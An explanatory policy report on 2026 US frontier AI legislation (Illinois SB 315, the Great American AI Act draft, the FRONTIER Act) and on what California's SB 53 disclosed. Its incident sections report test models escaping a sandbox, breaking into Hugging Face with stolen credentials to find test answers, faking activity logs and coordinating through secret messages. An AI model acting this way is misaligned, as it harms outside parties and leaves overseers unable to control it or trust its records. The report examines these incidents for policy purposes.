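Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, passed the legislature shortly before June 2026. Bullock describes its disclosure provisions as substantially identical to those of California and New York. Its main addition is an independent third-party audit. California's legislators had planned annual audits from 2030 in SB 53 but dropped them, the largest piece removed from that bill.

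An auditor in Illinois must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have "demonstrated competence". Bullock thinks the section is well designed but too vague to work on its own. The company chooses and pays the auditor, and the act gives no agency express power to write detailed rules. He expects auditors to compete by giving companies as little trouble as possible. A company's only reason to avoid a rubber-stamp audit would then be the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit after something went wrong.

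CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an "emerging consensus" among the states on publishing safety frameworks, and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three laws. Neither bill had passed into law by July 2026, when Bullock counted such laws only in California, New York and Illinois. Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office in all three states. The agreement between safety advocates and deregulation-minded analysts had therefore not yet produced a frontier disclosure law in any Republican-governed state.

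### How Mythos changed positions

In March 2026 the White House told Congress it should "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model better than any before it at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and the administration soon began to intervene in how companies released their models.

It did so at first without a law. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out that the White House had no specific authority to block a model and no concrete threshold for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the White House's request, but that would have worsened an already poor relationship. Ball called the result an "informal, highly improvised" form of licensing. He had objected to SB 1047 partly because companies could not know in advance what it required of them, and this arrangement was even harder to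 predict.

In early June President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary pre-release tests of frontier models' hacking abilities, with the National Security Agency in charge. Some officials had considered compulsory approval like that required for new drugs. On 12 June the government used export controls to stop Anthropic from letting any foreign national, including those living in the United States, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic found the order too complex to apply selectively and cut off every customer. A bipartisan group in Congress objected to the controls. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reported that the administration also asked OpenAI that month to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners.

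After these events, opponents of regulation were comparing a disclosure law with a different alternative. In 2024 the alternative to SB 1047 was roughly no regulation, but by June 2026 an official could take a product off the market overnight. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote that light-touch regulation might now help innovation by replacing unpredictable decisions with known rules. Bullock, who describes himself as "an AI safety guy", reached a similar conclusion. He took no side on whether the order against Anthropic was justified, but thought it showed that the government needed a legal process before the next emergency.

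OpenAI responded with a blueprint that would write the three state laws into federal law and then preempt the states. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is an annotated copy of that blueprint. Its main concern is that Congress could abolish state rules in a day, while test methods and qualified assessors would take years to develop, so there might be no working rules in the meantime.

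### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June, joined by two more Republicans and two more Democrats. Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would accept preemption, and Trahan wrote that Mythos had persuaded her to support the bill. The export order against Anthropic came eight days after the draft, so it affected how people received the draft but not why its sponsors wrote it.

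The House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* covers education, jobs and cybersecurity as well as frontier AI. Its disclosure section borrows heavily from California's SB 53, and Bullock found that some provisions repeat that law almost word for word. The bill uses the same thresholds to define a large frontier developer, 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue. Such a developer would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. Every new frontier model would need a transparency report by the day of release.

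The draft is stricter than SB 53 in several ways. Developers would have to report stolen model weights within 15 days, even if nobody had been hurt. The maximum fine is $1 million, as in SB 53, but each day counts as a separate violation, so a month-long violation could lead to $30 million in fines. The Commerce Department could set the "minimum quality" of what companies publish, which would address the complaint that a developer can satisfy SB 53 by describing almost no precautions.

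The larger change is a system of licensed *independent verification organisations*, private bodies that would inspect each large developer twice a year. They would check whether the company had followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. Their test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of each. This is hard to apply because verifiers might disagree about, for example, whether faster medical research is worth a small chance of a man-made epidemic.

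The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the verifiers and get $100 million a year. It is the successor to the AI Safety Institute, which Ball and Kokotajlo had wanted to receive capability notices. The center could not veto a model's release. Bullock also found no clear penalty for a company that gives the verifier access, reads its criticism and changes nothing.

The draft's whistleblower section covers employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, which would include breaking a published framework. It would not protect an employee who reported a serious danger that broke no rule, although Grassley's bill, still before Congress, would. Bullock called this gap a serious defect and added that state laws already protect people who report violations. Cato preferred the narrow version because it would make it harder for employees facing dismissal to protect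 themselves by making an accusation.

In exchange, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. The federal disclosure and verification sections would expire on the same day as this pause. Ball's 2025 draft was better for safety advocates because it let the pause lapse but kept the disclosure duties. Inspections would begin after a year, so they would run for about two years unless Congress renewed the law. Cato also disliked the expiry date, because it thought three years was too short for a system meant to give companies certainty.

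### Reactions to the June draft

Preemption drew most of the criticism. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by the states into a maximum. His group had already started an advertising campaign in Trahan's state, Roll Call reported. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against preemption. Some members of Congress whose support the sponsors needed also objected. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a non-starter, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment".

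The draft's effect on state laws depended on what counted as regulating development. Trahan's office counted the three frontier laws, a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on labelling AI content. Bullock expected courts to include more. He compared the draft with a federal law that stopped states from regulating slaughterhouses. When California banned the sale of certain meat, the Supreme Court struck down the ban because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses. By the same logic, courts might strike down a state law on chatbots for children if a company could obey it only by training its model differently.

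Bullock considered the federal half of the draft the best framework yet proposed, but he judged the draft as a whole "net-negative as written". He would have accepted a bill that displaced only state laws on transparency, audits and incident reports, because a federal rule would replace each of them. He was more concerned about future state laws. States had found it much easier than Congress to legislate, and he expected them to pass stronger laws from 2027 to 2029 if the risks grew.

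Cato gave the disclosure rules qualified approval. It thought they would make companies "show their work" and leave a record for judging their conduct later, without dictating how they managed risk. It also liked private verifiers because they might expose an administration that used invented safety concerns to punish a company it disliked. But it warned that whoever controls the licences may end up serving the industry, a familiar problem in other licensed trades. In *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, American Action Forum asked whether transparency and accountability were enough to govern frontier risks, a question safety advocates had put to Ball in 2024.

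### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and the same four colleagues introduced a shorter bill on 23 July. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) drops the sections on schools and jobs and changes most of the terms on frontier AI.

| | June discussion draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish and follow a safety framework | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years |
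| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Outside checks | Licensed verifier, twice a year | Annual compliance audit, plus a licensed verifier for the very largest developers |
| Power to suspend a model | None | Secretary of Commerce |
| Whistleblower protection | For reports of federal violations | None |
| State laws displaced | Those specifically regulating model development | Those on disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk |
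| Expiry | After three years | None |

A developer counts as very large if it earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. Other large developers only need to have an auditor confirm that they followed their own frameworks. That requirement resembles Illinois's, including the need for an auditor with "demonstrated competence". It also addresses part of Bullock's criticism of Illinois, since neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial stake in the other and payment may not depend on the result.

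The spending threshold has a different precedent in Ball's 2025 draft, which also covered developers that had spent at least $1 billion over 36 months. His draft barred states from adopting or enforcing laws that put new obligations on developers in listed subjects, and the FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same formula. These similarities are closer than any between SB 53 and the 2024 TIME article, and they are unlikely to all be coincidental. But *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, does not credit Ball, so the similarities suggest but don't prove that he influenced the bill.

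The sponsors weakened the threshold by requiring revenue as well as spending. Safe Superintelligence, which has no product for sale, could spend $10 billion without having to publish a framework. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, wants the top tier to include any company that meets either the revenue or the spending threshold.

#### Inspections

The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. A licensed verifier chosen by the developer would then have access to the developer's records, staff and systems. The verifier would report at least every six months to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any weakness, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether that was enough. The developer would have to publish a redacted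 copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

Suppose researchers at one of the largest companies discover, between two reports, that an unreleased model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. If the verifier concluded that the company's safeguards were no longer adequate, it would have seven days to tell the company and the Under Secretary. If it thought a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. These deadlines are far firmer than anything in the TIME proposal, but the notices would go to officials, not the public.

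The bill still does not expressly require a company to carry out the verifier's recommendations. A company that responds on time but refuses to change might pay no penalty, as long as it was following its own framework and the danger did not amount to an imminent catastrophe. Publication would at least reveal the refusal, unless too much was redacted.

King thinks competition will raise the verifiers' standards, because no developer wants to hire one with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. That does not answer Bullock's worry about Illinois, because a developer may avoid a slow verifier and still prefer a lenient one. The stronger safeguard is that a verifier must lose its licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate protection, unless it had reported the problem and the company had failed to act. But the bill would shield licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe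 except for wilful misconduct, so a careless verifier could lose its licence but would not have to pay damages.

#### Emergency orders

Ball and Kokotajlo's article did not discuss anything like the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last up to 45 days. The Secretary would normally have to warn the company and let it fix the problem, but could skip the warning if there was no time. A full order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and someone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

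These are severe powers, but the same section limits the government. Its process would be the only way for any official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Congress would learn of each order within three days, and the company could demand a hearing. An administration that wanted to repeat the June action against Fable 5 on that ground would have to use this process. The section could therefore appeal both to people who fear improvised licensing and to people who want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model.

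The limits are weakest at the start, because no court could review the first order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A mistaken order could keep a company's best model offline for weeks before a judge saw the evidence.

#### Preemption

The bill would override state rules in the three areas where Bullock had wanted a one-for-one exchange. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI and apply general laws. It is unclear whether California could still enforce SB 53, because the bill has the same ambiguity as Ball's draft. The bill forbids states to "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and King reads this as covering new state rules.

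The exchange is uneven because the federal duties apply only above 10^26 operations, while the ban protects developers of models of any size. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models below that threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic could release such a model without a federal transparency report, and no state could pass a new law requiring one. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it. King objected to this, as did *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong. If developers keep finding ways to train better models with less computing power, the federal law would cover fewer of the best models each year, and the states would be unable to cover the rest.

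### What survives of the 2024 proposal

The FRONTIER Act contains none of Ball and Kokotajlo's four measures in the form they proposed. Commerce might learn of a dangerous new capability from a verifier or from the quarterly summaries of internal risks, but the developer would not have to announce it to the public. A developer could also postpone the public transparency report if it released a model to selected customers under a confidentiality agreement for security reasons, as long as it sent the report to Commerce.

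The bill does not mention model specs. The transparency report would state a model's intended uses, as in California, but a company could still keep its instructions to the model secret. Developers would not have to make safety cases either. The closest equivalent is the verifier's published assessment, which is better in one respect because an outsider writes it and has to decide whether the precautions are adequate. But it covers the company's practices as a whole, so it might not include an argument about any particular model.

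The missing whistleblower section is the hardest omission to justify. Ball had called whistleblower protection essential, and it had caused the least disagreement in 2024. Obernolte himself had introduced the House version of Grassley's bill. *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, described the FRONTIER Act as an update of the "Commerce-focused portions" of the June draft. This may explain the omission, since the draft had sent retaliation complaints to the Department of Labor. The FRONTIER Act would leave state whistleblower laws in place, so an employee in California could still report a breach of the federal rules, but it would not protect employees in states without such laws.

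The sponsors replaced the four measures with audits, licensed verifiers and emergency orders. The two men had wanted something similar to private inspection, but they had left it out of their article, and neither had proposed giving a private body a federal licence and a legal right to see everything. The emergency powers go well beyond what the two men agreed on. They are closer to SB 1047, which would have made developers hold back dangerous models, except that the government would make that decision instead of the developer.

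### The bill's supporters and critics

People from both sides of the SB 1047 fight welcomed the FRONTIER Act. King, whose employer had republished the TIME article in 2024, called it the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier risks. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had worked on SB 1047, said the bill was "meaningfully better" than the June draft. Bullock, who had called that draft net-negative, described the new bill as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the draft, also supported the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

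Their reasons differed, much as Ball's and Kokotajlo's had. King liked that the bill wrote few technical standards into law and left companies free to change their own frameworks. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill "only the first step". A company that supports the bill because it expects the rules to stay light is relying on Congress not to take the further steps Subramanyam wants.

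Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* made the sharpest criticism, that preemption would start at once and never expire, while the market for verifiers would take years to develop. The bill's text supports this point, because the largest developers would not need a verifier until a year after Commerce had licensed the first one able to take on a client, and the bill sets no deadline for that. The group also objected to letting a company decide whether to release its own model, since the company would weigh the model's benefits against its risks while standing to profit from the release.

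The new office might not be ready, because the FRONTIER Act appropriates nothing for the Under Secretary, who would have to license verifiers, set standards and review incident reports. The June draft had offered $100 million a year. The LessWrong post predicted an "unprepared, underpowered office". This is a practical objection rather than one of principle, and Congress could fix the problem by adding an appropriation to the bill.

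In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation published its own plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). Government examiners would do the main safety checks, with accredited private verifiers in a supporting role. In the last phase, the government would assign one verifier to each kind of risk. This deals more directly with the danger of lenient inspectors, because a company could not switch verifiers after a harsh report. Developers would also have to report every quarter on how far AI was automating their own research, the development that Kokotajlo most feared would happen in secret. Ball had told Labenz that government inspectors would miss the serious dangers, so the plan offers less common ground than private verification had.

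The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its energy and commerce committee and its science committee, and King urged both to send it to the floor. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies when the June draft appeared. Axios also expected a bipartisan AI bill to struggle to pass the House and the Senate.

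## What the disclosure laws have produced so far

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. In its first eleven months, large developers published safety frameworks under it, and the state opened a confidential channel for reports of dangerous incidents. The most alarming news about frontier AI that year was that models had escaped from tests and attacked outside companies. This came to light through a victim, voluntary disclosures by developers, journalists and an investigation under much older statutes, not through SB 53.

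### Detailed and vague frameworks

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with SB 53 by publishing what Bullock calls a "barebones" framework. By his account it describes the company's precautions in cursory and general terms, and California has no realistic way to demand the detail that xAI's competitors usually provide.

Anthropic's October 2024 policy, written before any law required one, shows why the extra detail is useful. It specified which abilities had thresholds, when the company had to run its tests and who decided on the results. If Anthropic had then released a much larger model without those tests, a critic could have pointed to the promise it had broken, which would not have been possible if the policy had said only that the company manages its risks.

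SB 53 may discourage detail in safety frameworks. A large developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework, and the state could fine it for breaking an exact promise, so vague promises carry less legal risk. The Future of Life Institute, which grades nine leading AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain danger thresholds, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Competition alone could explain those changes, but SB 53 also allows a company to loosen its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

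The reports that companies publish with new models are also hard to attribute to the law, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models were probably too small for SB 53 to require a report.

In *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report of November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues described SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. They thought California's early choices about how detailed a framework should be, which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports would shape how the state managed AI risk for years.

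Ball sat on the report's advisory group. One of the writers has since joined the state office that receives incident reports. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the 2025 California Report, has since joined Anthropic, one of the companies the law covers. The writers called the law "a critical first step" but wrote that California still had to build up its capacity to assess models, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI fully automates the research that produces better AI.

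### The attack on Hugging Face

The need for better incident reporting had become obvious that July, when models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. KQED gives OpenAI's account of how it happened. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack, so it switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It ran them in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software libraries.

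The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to move through OpenAI's network to a computer connected to the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, partly with stolen credentials, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI had not yet released one of the models.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement days later.

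OpenAI did not have to report the attack to California under SB 53. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been hurt, and most of the law's reporting categories require an injury, a death or a catastrophe. KQED also pointed out that the law excludes the sort of safety test OpenAI was running.

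That reading may be too generous to OpenAI. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, even if no one is injured. In late August, after the hearing, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the attack. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

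The law's exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke the deception itself. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the faked logs might fall outside the exclusion. OpenAI could still argue that the logs did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe, and the law provides no standard for deciding whether they did.

The investigation depended on OpenAI's consent. The company limited it to 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the failure. An auditor with a legal right of access would not have needed to accept those terms. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the investigators had done a good job but had said very little about the company's organisational failures.

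### What the public and the state found out

Other incidents came out over the following months, by several routes.

| Incident | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|
| Models under test at OpenAI attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced the breach, and OpenAI later identified the cause |
| An unreleased OpenAI model escapes its sandbox and posts to GitHub, a site for sharing code | OpenAI disclosed it |
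| OpenAI agents hijack a German website in May | Reuters reported it |
| Agents at Anthropic and Meta gain unauthorised access to other organisations' systems | The companies disclosed it |
| OpenAI loses control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | The state attorney general put the number in a lawsuit |

SB 53 did not cover the German, Anthropic or Meta incidents either, according to Mission Local. In July, KQED had found only two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had disclosed any containment failure, and noted that the others could have had failures without disclosing them. Companies that disclose failures may therefore look less safe than those that don't. A legal duty to report would remove that disadvantage, but only if it covered incidents like these.

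Companies may have told the state more than the public knows. Incident reports, employees' complaints and summaries of risks from internal use are exempt from public records requests, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. Until the first anonymised yearly summary comes out in 2027, outsiders cannot tell how many reports California has received, if any.

Legislators were not much better informed, although SB 53 was meant to supply evidence for policy. At the August hearing, seven months after the law took effect, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that reviewed it, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". She also said that when the law passed, no frontier company had met its thresholds for an incident report. The state may pass reports to the legislature, but must first weigh trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.

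### The lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August. At the end of September he served a subpoena on OpenAI, and his office was also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November.

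The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had already escaped, and that it broke its own internal policies.

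The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53, which forbids very similar conduct. This may be because SB 53 provides for fines, whereas the state is asking the court to make OpenAI stop testing its models so dangerously. Breaking an internal policy also might not violate SB 53, because such a policy is not necessarily part of a published framework.

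OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge" that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. Its spokesperson said the company took misalignment seriously and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The complaint, on which no court has yet ruled, instead accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

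For anyone interested in disclosure, the most important fact in the case is the figure of more than 80 incidents, which SB 53 did not bring to light. OpenAI gave the figure to the attorney general's office, so it is more than an accusation, but it doesn't show how serious the incidents were. A loss of control might mean an attack on another company or an agent opening a file it was told to leave alone.

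ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would rest on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The Hugging Face case roughly fit that prediction. It began with a victim's announcement and continued with press reports and a subpoena.

### The cryptography statement of December 2026

Ball and Kokotajlo's first measure would have required developers to disclose major new capabilities to the public while letting them keep their methods secret. No state adopted it, but in December 2026 two companies voluntarily did something close to it.

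Anthropic and OpenAI first told the US government about the cryptographic weaknesses they had found. On 2 December, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that "American SI [Super Intelligence] companies have disclosed discoveries" that affected some of the cryptography in use, as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Three days later, the companies identified themselves in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They wrote that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

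The first announcement closely matches the anonymous route in the 2024 article, with other federal agencies in place of the AI Safety Institute. The companies then went further than the article's proposal required by giving their names in the joint statement.

They withheld almost everything else, including their methods, the exact dates of their discoveries and the names of any algorithms. They also restricted access to the findings and consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when".

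No state frontier law seems to have required the statement. SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer releases a model, and these models were unreleased. A mathematical weakness found in a test is not a critical safety incident unless it leads to harm or the model deceives its developer. The companies might have had to mention the risk to California in a confidential summary, but not to the public. The disclosure rules in New York and Illinois are nearly the same.

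#### Whether secrecy about the method worked

The public learned enough to act. The companies said the weaknesses did not affect the federal government's new post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to resist quantum computers. They moved up their own switch to those standards, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027, and urged everyone else to switch sooner too. A hospital's IT department can follow that advice without knowing how the attack works.

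But the advice leaves out who is most exposed. Bitcoin, for example, uses a type of mathematics called elliptic curves to prove that an owner has authorised a payment, and the companies did not reveal whether the weaknesses affect it. The three agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA, in a separate notice on the same day, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief.

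Cryptography also raises a problem that Ball and Kokotajlo didn't discuss. They assumed that a company could disclose what a model can do without revealing how it does it. But a company that announces its model can break a particular algorithm tells every rival and hostile government that the algorithm has a weakness to look for. The companies may have had good reason to say less than the 2024 measure would have required.

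Four months earlier, Anthropic had been able to say much more. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described in detail an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher (one that encrypts and decrypts data with the same key). Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing the details put nobody at immediate risk.

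Outsiders could also check some of that work. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that a full attack like the one on HAWK is easy to verify, because anyone given the code can confirm that it recovers secret keys. The AES result, a subtler speed-up, was harder to check. A computer-checked proof helps with such results, but a human expert still has to confirm that the theorem describes the right problem. In December the companies published neither code nor proof, so the public had to rely on them and the officials they had briefed.

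The disclosures were also weak on timing. The 2024 measure called for a notice when a developer first observed a capability, but Anthropic and OpenAI say only that they made their discoveries "in recent months". They are keeping the exact dates secret, so outsiders can't tell how long they waited before telling the public. Both companies say they reported to the government promptly. Delaying public disclosure is easy to justify here because defenders need time to prepare, but a company with a weaker reason could use the same wording.

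Kokotajlo and Ball had feared that a company might develop a world-changing ability that only it and perhaps the most senior American officials knew about. That was roughly the situation with these weaknesses for an unknown period in 2026. The December announcements revealed that the weaknesses exist, but not where they are.

### Whether disclosure informed later policy

Kokotajlo had hoped that transparency would create the conditions for stronger rules, and Ball had predicted in August 2024 that facts would change the debate. Both had started to happen in California by the end of 2026.

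On 18 November, Newsom's administration published recommendations for tougher AI laws, summarised in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Under these, the state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies instead of letting each write its own. Independent assessors would test models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would report more kinds of incident and prepare verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

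Newsom had also recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The November proposals are only recommendations, but they include versions of the audits and shutdown capability in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

His administration linked the proposals to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. So information about failures inside AI companies did lead to proposals for stronger rules. But most of what the public knew about those incidents had come from voluntary statements, outside investigators, reporters and a subpoena. The main lesson from SB 53's reporting rules was that they were too narrow.

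SB 53 also influenced policy as a model for other states. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues credit it with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. But New York's governor signed that state's act before SB 53 took effect, so New York copied the law before it had produced any evidence.

### Whether the law was too weak or too burdensome

The first year's results better support the view that disclosure would be too weak. A company could satisfy the law with a vague framework, and the largest known loss of control over AI agents did not trigger a report.

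Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. He had written the bill and was running for Congress at the time, so he had a stake in that view. Calvin was more cautious, saying that mandatory audits and further duties could have begun to address the problem. SB 1047 would have required its first outside audits in 2026. An auditor might have questioned a sandbox linked to the rest of OpenAI's network, but might also have missed a flaw that nobody knew about.

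Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna still thought regulation belonged at the federal level. Newsom's office responded to criticism by pointing out that he had signed SB 53, a law "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". That reply shows a little of the complacency about modest laws that Steve Newman warned of in 2024, though the November recommendations suggest that the complacency did not last.

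The fear that disclosure would burden companies heavily has much less support. After the attack, OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, called for SB 53 to be strengthened. Barmann also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported a comprehensive AI bill in Congress. xAI's thin framework suggests that a company can meet at least one of the law's main duties with little effort.

This evidence is indirect, because a company may back a stricter law to get the same rules everywhere or to repair its reputation, and still find the present one expensive. The trade associations had objected to the quarterly summaries of internal risks and to having to justify redactions. Lawyers and safety researchers inside the companies do this work, and outsiders cannot tell how many hours a confidential summary took to write.
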